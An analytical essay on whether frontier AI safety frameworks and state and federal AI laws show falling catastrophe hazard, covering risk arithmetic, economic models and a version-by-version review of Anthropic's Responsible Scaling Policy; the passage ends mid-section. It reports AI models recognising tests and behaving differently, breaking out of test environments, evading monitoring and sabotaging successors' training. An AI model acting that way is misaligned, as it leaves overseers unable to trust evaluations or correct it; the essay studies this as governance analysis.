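# Do maturing frontier AI safety frameworks and laws show that AI hazard is falling?

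## Frontier safety frameworks, frontier AI laws and the idea of hazard

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI company explains how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The companies that write these documents are called frontier developers because they train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Participants at a 2024 summit in Seoul used "frontier AI" to mean models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Some laws also base a developer's duties on its size. Illinois places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois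 Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund. The frameworks change often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for severe risks, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework alone in its index, *Published company policies*. Since 2025 the European Union and three US states have also written parts of the practice into law. Observers disagree about whether the frameworks and laws make a catastrophe less likely.

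### How a framework works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply specified safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called the capability threshold.

Suppose a developer preparing a new model starts from a threat model, a plausible route from the AI model to a disaster. In a common one, somebody with little training uses the AI model to make a biological weapon. The developer sets its threshold at the point where this becomes possible, such as when the model can give significant practical help to a person with a basic scientific education.

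Evaluators then test the model. They may compare its answers to difficult biology questions with those of experts, or run uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps novices with the work. They try to draw out everything the model can do, because a test that misses some capabilities would understate the danger. If the model stays clearly below the threshold, the developer releases it with ordinary precautions.

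If the model crosses the threshold, stronger safeguards apply. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Others limit what customers can do with the model by filtering requests and answers, checking who gets access, and monitoring for suspicious use. The developer then assesses the remaining risk, sometimes in a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

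Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, hold it back until the safeguards are ready, as a pause commitment requires, or go ahead without them. Some versions of Anthropic's framework had a competitor clause for the last case, a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if rivals were not meeting similar standards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the twelve published frameworks and found conditions for halting a release in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight.

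The procedure has worked roughly as designed at least once. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). But they still released the models, so the episode doesn't show whether a company would pause.

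Most frameworks don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where the approach includes explicit numerical limits on risk. The thresholds in frameworks mark levels of ability, so a developer can keep every promise in its framework without stating what probability of catastrophe it has accepted.

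### Misuse and misalignment

In the biological example, a person has the harmful intention and uses the model as a tool, which is misuse. Misalignment is a different problem, in which the AI system itself pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues cite a small laboratory example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to the location instead of the coin, and nothing in its training had separated the two.

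The worst outcome of misalignment is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system that can undermine oversight, has a propensity to do so, and works in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

At Seoul in 2024, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's (2024) examples of such risks included help with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. In METR's comparison of twelve company frameworks, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware, but only three list misalignment or loss of control by name: those of Google DeepMind, the South Korean internet company Naver, and xAI. Six cover automated AI research, which bears on loss of control less directly,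 because a model that can do such research could speed up the development of far more capable models. Anthropic added a category for sabotage by its own models in February 2026, after METR's comparison.

The imbalance probably exists partly because misuse is easier to test for. A developer can assume that malicious people exist and measure only whether the model helps them. To test for misalignment, evaluators also have to find out what the model is inclined to do, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Experts also disagree about which combination of abilities would make loss of control possible, so there is no obvious place to set the threshold.

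The safeguards differ as well. A filter on customers' requests does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company before customers use it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models reached beyond their test environments. A procedure tied to the decision to release a model catches such behaviour late. A framework can therefore become much better at protecting against weapons misuse and still offer little evidence about misalignment.

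### From company policies to laws, 2023–2026

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).
- 2025: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears, as a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act.
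- 29 September 2025: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and announces it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).
- November 2025: Bengio and colleagues count at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year.
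- 19 December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signs the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Polk (2026) notes.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois becomes the third state with such a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report.
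- 29 September 2026: President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI.

These measures differ in legal force. The company frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the federal accord is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The state laws are binding, but they mainly require companies to publish and report information, without requiring them to reach a set level of safety. Illinois also requires an annual outside audit, but that requirement and the requirement to have a framework do not take effect until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

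### Hazard and cumulative risk

Hazard is the probability that an event happens in a given period, usually a year, if it has not happened before. Here the event is a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many years. Even a small hazard adds up if it never shrinks. At one in a hundred per year, a catastrophe within a century is more likely than not. If the hazard falls quickly enough, the cumulative risk can stay below a fixed ceiling indefinitely, so the trend matters as well as the current level.

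Nobody can measure the hazard directly, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the hazard is one in a thousand or one in ten. People who want to know the trend have to rely on indirect signs, and the growing body of frameworks and laws is an obvious candidate.

Hazard is also a property of the world as a whole. Even if a developer gets better every year at controlling a model of any given ability, the yearly hazard could still rise because the newest models are more capable, more numerous and connected to more important systems. Other developers might make no such progress.

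Maturing frameworks and laws show that the hazard of a misalignment catastrophe is falling only if three conditions hold. Better frameworks and laws must change what developers do. Those changes must reduce the danger from misaligned systems as well as from people who want to build weapons. And they must reduce it faster than growing capabilities increase it, including at the least careful developers. If any of these conditions fails, the hazard could be rising even as the frameworks and laws improve.

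### Three readings of the same history

One reading is that institutions are learning, meaning that experience leads to lasting changes in rules and conduct that make failure less likely. Some evidence supports this. Several developers updated their frameworks in 2025 with new sections on misalignment, manipulation by AI, and models that copy themselves. Illinois required outside audits, which California and New York had not. The signatories of the federal accord agreed that companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, after three of the six had disclosed incidents of roughly that kind. But a new clause written after an accident shows only that someone noticed the accident. If institutions are learning, their conduct should improve too, even where it is expensive, and similar failures should become rarer for models of similar ability.

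A less friendly reading is that promises weaken once keeping them becomes burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that some of its earlier commitments made sense only if competitors matched them. As Williams and Freund point out, it kept the protections it already had and weakened its commitments to stronger ones in the future, which is roughly what one would expect if the burden of keeping them were driving the change. New York's law has a similar history. Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the wording of a weaker California law, and legislators then won back some of their stronger provisions (City & State New York, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). Writing about the federal accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day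 of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu describes self-regulation as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

The Anthropic case is not conclusive, though. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive after looking at it more closely. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to make that finding. The new version introduced regular risk reports that assess the overall danger, explain the decision to proceed, and also cover some models the company uses only internally. On this view, an honest account of the risk is worth more than a promise the company would not have kept. That may well be true, but reporting that the risk is high does not by itself lower it.

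On the third reading, the documents are weak evidence however they change, because hazard depends mostly on what AI systems can do and on the least careful developer with a sufficiently capable system. Anthropic's argument for its 2026 revision supports this reading, since it assumes that the level of catastrophic risk depends on the actions of all frontier developers. Framework coverage is also incomplete. Six of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China, are not on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, although the signatories had agreed to release their thresholds before a summit in early 2025. Meanwhile, capabilities advance independently of the documents. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete autonomously has doubled every seven months on average since 2019.

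In its extreme form, this third view is implausible. If a handful of companies train the most capable models, much of the hazard at any moment depends on how careful those companies are, so a framework that really governed their conduct would matter. Practices also spread. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and legislators in California, New York and the EU built on it too, so a good rule at one company can become a requirement for its rivals. Bad rules can spread in the same way, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

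## When falling hazard keeps cumulative risk bounded, and what would show that it falls

To avoid a catastrophe for a hundred years, the world has to get through each of the hundred years. If hₜ is the hazard in year t, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − hₜ, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms. The cumulative risk is the rest:

cumulative risk after n years = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

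If the hazard is below 1 in every year, the long-run cumulative risk stays below certainty exactly when the sum of the yearly hazards, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …, converges to a finite total. Because 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus that sum, so it shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum converges, the later hazards are small enough that together they remove only part of the remaining chance of survival.

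Three invented paths, all starting at 1% a year, show the difference.

| Yearly hazard | Sum of all hazards | Cumulative risk after 100 years | Cumulative risk in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | No limit | 63% | Certainty |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year | 10% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | No limit | 5% | Certainty |

On the last path, the hazard falls every year, and for more than 12,000 years the cumulative risk is lower than on the path where the hazard falls by a tenth. Catastrophe is still certain eventually because the hazard falls too slowly, but the cumulative risk reaches one half only after about 10³⁰ years. For the next century, the size of the hazard in the coming decades therefore matters more than convergence. The example shows that "the hazard is falling" is a weaker claim than "the cumulative risk is bounded",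 and that no finite record of falling hazard can prove the stronger claim.

A cap on the hazard doesn't bound the cumulative risk either. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has suggested limiting the existential risk from each frontier developer to, for example, 1% a month. That comes to about 11% over a year, as Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI development. Three developers at the cap would together create about a 30% risk a year. Such a limit makes sense only if the dangerous period is short.

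### Exposure and failure

The hazard is roughly the number of opportunities for catastrophe that arise in a year, called exposure, times the chance that the safeguards fail on any one of them, as long as the numbers are small. Exposure grows with the capability of AI systems, the number of developers and the scale of use.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI systems have 1,000 opportunities a year to cause a catastrophe and that safeguards fail once in every 100,000 opportunities. The annual hazard is about 1%. Some years later, safeguards fail once in every 200,000 opportunities, but there are 3,000 opportunities a year. The hazard has risen by half, to about 1.5%, even though every developer can truthfully report that its safeguards fail half as often.

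Exposure could plausibly triple in a year. METR estimates that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, which is slightly more than a tripling each year, though nobody knows how task length translates into exposure. If exposure did triple every year, the chance of failure would have to fall by more than two thirds every year for the hazard to fall.

Safety policy can improve steadily and still fail to keep cumulative risk bounded. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic study of existential risk from technology in general, gives an example in which policy divides the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years while advancing technology multiplies it. If technology's contribution grows more slowly than 1 + t, the hazards add up to a finite total and long-run survival is possible. If it grows faster than 1 + t, catastrophe is eventually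 certain, although policy improves at the same pace. This is true even if technology's contribution grows more slowly than (1 + t)², in which case the hazard itself falls every year.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar split to competing AI companies, with misalignment as the danger. More capable models raise the hazard, and accumulated safety knowledge scales it down. Gan also distinguishes the danger of using existing models, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. A pause in development removes only the second danger. With the numbers Gan chose, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

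In this model the two factors affect each other. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their pace, the probability of catastrophe over the whole transition to AI that surpasses human experts would fall from 75% to 63%. But a delay would then prevent less danger, so each company puts more computing power into capability research, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the higher levels of productivity that Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

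Most of the gain remains, which is a reason not to dismiss safety work as self-defeating. The figures deserve little trust, because the 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses to illustrate a scenario, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Better safeguards can encourage developers to take on more exposure, but the direction of this effect is more believable than its size.

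### The weakest developer

Hazards add up across developers just as they do across years. If four careful developers each create a hazard of 0.1% a year and a careless fifth creates 2%, the total is about 2.4%. It would still be 2% if the four careful developers removed their own risk completely. The world's hazard can't fall below the careless developer's, and if that developer never improves, its hazard alone adds up without limit over the years and makes catastrophe certain in the long run.

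The lowest level the hazard can reach depends on what the careless developer can build. A company whose models are far behind may not create much of this hazard yet, and it may copy safety methods that the leaders publish. But it may later train a model as dangerous as the leaders' models, perhaps after the leaders have learned to handle theirs. The practices of the worst company with a sufficiently capable model are therefore more informative about whether the world's hazard is falling than the best company's framework.

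The result is somewhat more hopeful in Gan's model, because rivals react to one another. When one of three companies cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three companies to the same low level would bring it to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. But if the commercial prize for leadership is small compared with what each company stands to keep anyway, rivals respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

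In the model, risk also rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two racing companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan's comparison assumes that extra companies add no danger at a given pace of research, so the whole increase comes from stronger competition.

### Can a society buy its hazard down?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a serious economic argument that the hazard should eventually fall. In their main model, technology makes society richer and, if people do nothing about it, more dangerous. A planner decides at each moment how much consumption to give up for safety. At first people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so the planner accepts the danger. As they become richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety, and the hazard peaks and then declines. Trammell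 and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar rise and fall that some economists have proposed for pollution.

Whether the decline is fast enough depends on a number, γ, that describes how quickly the value of extra consumption fades as people get richer:

- If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, its sum is finite, and long-run survival is possible.
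- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to one over the number of years, and catastrophe is certain in the end.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is again certain.

The paper favours values above 1, partly because they fit macroeconomic evidence, and uses 1.5 in a simulation that starts with a hazard of 0.1% a year today. The hazard rises for about 25 years before it falls, and humanity's chance of surviving in the long run is about 65%. For these values, the paper's formula gives an eventual decline of 0.4% a year, so the hazard would take more than 170 years to halve.

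The result needs some strong premises. Technology must keep growing, and it must always be possible to lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all additional wealth on safety. The planner must also choose well, but need not care much about the distant future. In an earlier model that Aschenbrenner developed alone, averting an eventual catastrophe may be impossible if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

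Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that we should simply assume risk will fall sharply. The paper challenges the view that existential risk is very high now and that reducing it therefore has astronomical value. Thorstad shows that this view requires a short dangerous period followed by very low risk. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two such centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten.

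People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Thorstad replies that future technologies will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Growing wisdom or cooperation is not an adequate answer either without a detailed account of how it would reduce the risk. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people whose safety they consider by at most twenty. Thorstad thinks that is far too little to explain the required fall in risk.

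Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve probably the best argument for falling hazard but has two main objections to Aschenbrenner's early version. The first is that consumption drives the risk in that model, whereas the risks that worry most people, such as misaligned AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. Safety technologies can also be dangerous. Research on deflecting asteroids, for example, could help someone direct one towards Earth. The second objection is that societies may not spend the right amount on safety, because it is a global public good and each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

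The objection about consumption largely doesn't apply to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, because its hazard depends directly on the level of technology. The objection about spending still applies, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results. This objection is the more damaging one for frontier AI. In Gan's model, each of three companies considers only a third of the hazard its own speed adds and also wants to win the commercial prize. They rush through the transition in 18 months, but would take 69 months if they could choose a common pace in their joint interest. Models that assume one sensible planner therefore describe such an industry poorly, unless laws or agreements make the companies act more like a single planner.

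Even if the optimistic model is right, growing safety effort doesn't show that the hazard has peaked. In the model's simplest version, nobody gives up anything for safety until the hazard is about to fall, so any effort would be a sign of a coming fall. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that feature unappealing, and they point out that a small change to the model lets effort and hazard rise together. They also believe that societies have given up more for safety as technology has advanced, but they concede that the hazard may have risen over the same period. The frameworks and laws since 2023 could therefore have appeared while the hazard was still rising.

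### How much a piece of evidence should count

A revised safety framework is evidence of learning only if it is more likely to appear when a company has learned than when it hasn't. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

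Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has had a serious safety failure and an observer thinks it equally likely that the company has or hasn't learned from it. A company that has learned publishes a revised framework with probability 0.9. A company that hasn't learned still has to satisfy customers, regulators and journalists, so it publishes one with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, so after seeing a revised framework, the observer's confidence that the company has learned rises from 50% to 53%.

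Suppose the company instead halts the training of a valuable model for several months. This is expensive, so even a company that has learned does it with probability 0.3, and one that hasn't learned does it with probability 0.05. Because a halt is six times as likely from a company that has learned, seeing one raises confidence that the company has learned from 50% to 86%. If the company doesn't halt, confidence falls only to 42%, because most companies that have learned wouldn't halt either.

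Many weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. If the eight revisions of Anthropic's framework were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, together they would raise an observer's confidence from 50% to about 72%. They are unlikely to be independent, because a company that revises its framework once to satisfy outsiders will probably do so again, so the later revisions add little.

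Observers can reasonably disagree about the inputs. Someone who suspects that companies halt training mainly under public pressure might raise the 0.05 to 0.2, and the same halt would then bring their confidence only to 60%. A revision that commits a company to an expensive safeguard before any law requires it is stronger evidence of learning than one that reorganises definitions, and a revision that removes such a commitment may be evidence against learning.

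Even at 86%, the observer has learned something about only one company, and the world's hazard also depends on exposure and the other developers.

### Text, conduct and outcome

These considerations suggest a rough ranking of the evidence, with text as the weakest kind. Frameworks, laws, accords and promises are easier to write than to carry out, and companies and governments have reasons to publish them whether or not anyone is safer. Text is still useful because outsiders can learn from it what to check, and a binding rule with penalties can change conduct.

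Conduct is stronger evidence because it can lose a company money or market position. A company might delay a release, pay for better security, give outsiders access that could embarrass it, or stop a training run, as OpenAI did in 2026. This evidence is strongest when the company could have avoided the loss. A pause in training is weak evidence if the next model isn't ready anyway, and so is an outside review if the company can suppress its conclusions.

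The most direct evidence about hazard comes from outcomes, meaning what AI systems actually do, such as how often they break out of a test environment, deceive their users or evade monitoring. If such failures become rarer for models of similar ability in similar use, safeguards are probably improving. But hazard also depends on the total number of serious failures, which can rise even as the failure rate falls if the systems are used much more.

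Outcome data can also mislead. When developers start looking harder or a law requires them to report, the number of known incidents rises even if the true number doesn't. The known number may fall because models have become better at recognising tests. Minor failures may have different causes from catastrophic ones, so fixing them might not reduce the hazard. A well-documented change in conduct that requires a developer to sacrifice something can therefore be better evidence than poor incident data.

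### Why quiet years prove little

The absence of a catastrophe is the outcome that matters most, but when catastrophes are rare, it provides almost no evidence about the level of hazard. Ten years without one would have a probability of about 90% if the hazard were a constant 1% a year, and 99% if it were a constant 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would be only 52% confident in the lower one after those ten years.

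Trends in hazard are even harder to detect. If the annual hazard starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the chance of five years without an event is 97%. If it halves every year instead, the chance is more than 99%, even though the hazard in the fifth year is 256 times lower than in the first case. People living through those five years could hardly tell whether the hazard was rising or falling.

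The same arithmetic limits what a longer record can rule out. Statisticians often rule out a hazard if it would have made a quiet record less than 5% likely. By that standard, three quiet years rule out only a constant hazard above 63% a year, and ruling out one above 1% takes about 300 quiet years. Older industries can study their accident rates because they have many accidents, or at least many similar machines running for many years. Frontier AI has a short history, and its models change every few months, so even a long record would mostly describe systems that developers had already replaced.

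A period without catastrophe is especially weak evidence that hazard is falling if the danger rises with capability. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard comes in the second half of the rise in capability. At full speed, that half takes only the last three months of an 18-month transition. The probability of catastrophe over the whole transition is 75%, but the first fifteen months would pass without one about 71% of the time.

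## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest frontier safety framework, and Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, so outsiders can check whether each revision made the policy stricter or weaker. Anthropic has made many changes of both kinds, but it weakened several promises at about the time they would have begun to burden the company.

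### The original promise and its exceptions

In version 1.0, of September 2023, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for more capable ones, such as models that could help people with modest resources make biological weapons. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, as it explained when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). In version 1.0, it also promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a more capable model but could not yet apply the safeguards the policy required for it.

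Anthropic hoped the promise would push its staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It already suspected that no company could reach the highest levels alone. It hoped that by the time those levels mattered, the danger would be obvious and governments would help.

The promise always had an exception. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe by developing AI recklessly. Version 2.0 widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out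 that this exception made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

Version 2.0 came out in October 2024, together with an admission. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tests of autonomous behaviour named in the policy, arguably without the policy update that this required.
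- Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin between current models and the threshold that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that none of this made its models much more dangerous, which is believable. But in three of the four cases, it responded mainly by changing the rule to fit what it had done. It lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months because short deadlines had led to rushed work, clarified the rule about replacing tests, and gave up the fixed safety margin because nobody could reliably predict the right one. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it mainly changed its own practice, by tracking such gaps systematically.

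Some of those changes were sensible, since one careful evaluation may reveal more than two hasty ones. But when models improve quickly, a longer interval between evaluations can let large capability gains go untested. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, as METR estimates, it grows by about 35% in three months and about 80% in six. A fourfold increase in effective computing power would still trigger an earlier assessment. No frontier AI law required Anthropic to report its shortfalls in 2024, so the admission is modest evidence of good faith, though weaker evidence of institutional learning.

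### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

The main changes in versions 2.0 to 2.2 went in both directions.

| Version | Change | Kind | Bears on misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | New threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research | Tightening | Yes |
| 2.0 | Ability to replicate autonomously leads to more testing, no longer to stronger safeguards | Loosening | Yes |
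| 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance | Mixed | Partly |
| 2.0 | Six months between assessments instead of three | Loosening | Partly |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 security no longer has to stop rivals from copying a model's abilities by training on its answers | Loosening | No |
| 2.0 | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with internal critique and outside advice | Tightening | Partly |
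| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme | Tightening | No |
| 2.1 | Two separate thresholds for AI research, with more detail on safeguards | Clarification | Yes |
| 2.1 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Loosening | Partly |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Loosening | Slightly |

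The change to how the policy treated autonomous replication appears reasonable. Anthropic had come to believe that these abilities did not justify ASL-3 safeguards at the level it first chose, and the new threshold for AI research covered a more serious route to loss of control.

The change in version 2.2 is harder to judge. Previously, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. From May 2025, it did not cover any sophisticated insiders, including a skilled employee who decides to steal a model's weights without a government's help. Anthropic reasoned that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's restrictions on any topic, would provide such access more easily than theft. It also said that the threat from automated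 AI research came mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which protection against theft would not prevent.

These are fair arguments, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it had to start meeting it, when it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had begun by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that commitment with a table of two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold. One set is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the other is what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide set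 on its own.

On security, Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 protections. But it now only recommends that the industry reach about the level that RAND, a research organisation, calls SL4, which would protect a model's weights from theft by states. The industry recommendations also cover insiders again. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with full access, including its chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

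Version 3.0 also added a category for sabotage by AI systems. It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. The immediate worry is that a model inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not do this, but it plans only to describe its own models' abilities and inclinations, its monitoring and the remaining risk. It expects to meet the stronger standard as well but does not guarantee this, because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

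Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 also no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously assessed without a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no reason. The omission of cyber operations looks worse after the 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models reached beyond their test environments.

Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost commitments. One is a risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than sixty pages on misalignment. It argues,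 among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and it admits that they may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026.

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which Anthropic publicly grades itself. It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks about three months before its target date. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find jailbreaks. This is progress, but it concerns filters against chemical and biological weapons, so we can infer little from it about misaligned models.

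Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The table compares versions 3.0 to 3.4, using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for the last version.

| Version | Change | Kind | Bears on misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No commitment to pause | Loosening | Yes |
| 3.0 | Stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Loosening | Partly |
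| 3.0 | Lower threshold for AI research disappears | Loosening | Yes |
| 3.0 | New category for sabotage by AI systems | Wider scope | Yes |
| 3.0 | Nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations disappear | Narrower scope | Partly |
| 3.0 | Risk reports and roadmap | Tightening | Yes |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Clarification | Yes |
| 3.1 | Statement that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it | Clarification | Yes |
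| 3.2 (April 2026) | More powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Tightening | Yes |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Change of scope | No |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI research threshold requires faster progress overall | Loosening | Yes |
| 3.4 | At least 200 employees see the full risk report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Loosening | Yes |
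| 3.4 | Risk reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Loosening | Slightly |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Tightening | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's new powers are among the more useful changes. Since version 3.2, the trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Otherwise, the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. But the board must only consult the trust before changing the policy, not get its consent, so the trust cannot prevent another loosening.

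### The threshold for automated AI research

The change that matters most for misalignment received less attention than the pause. From March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

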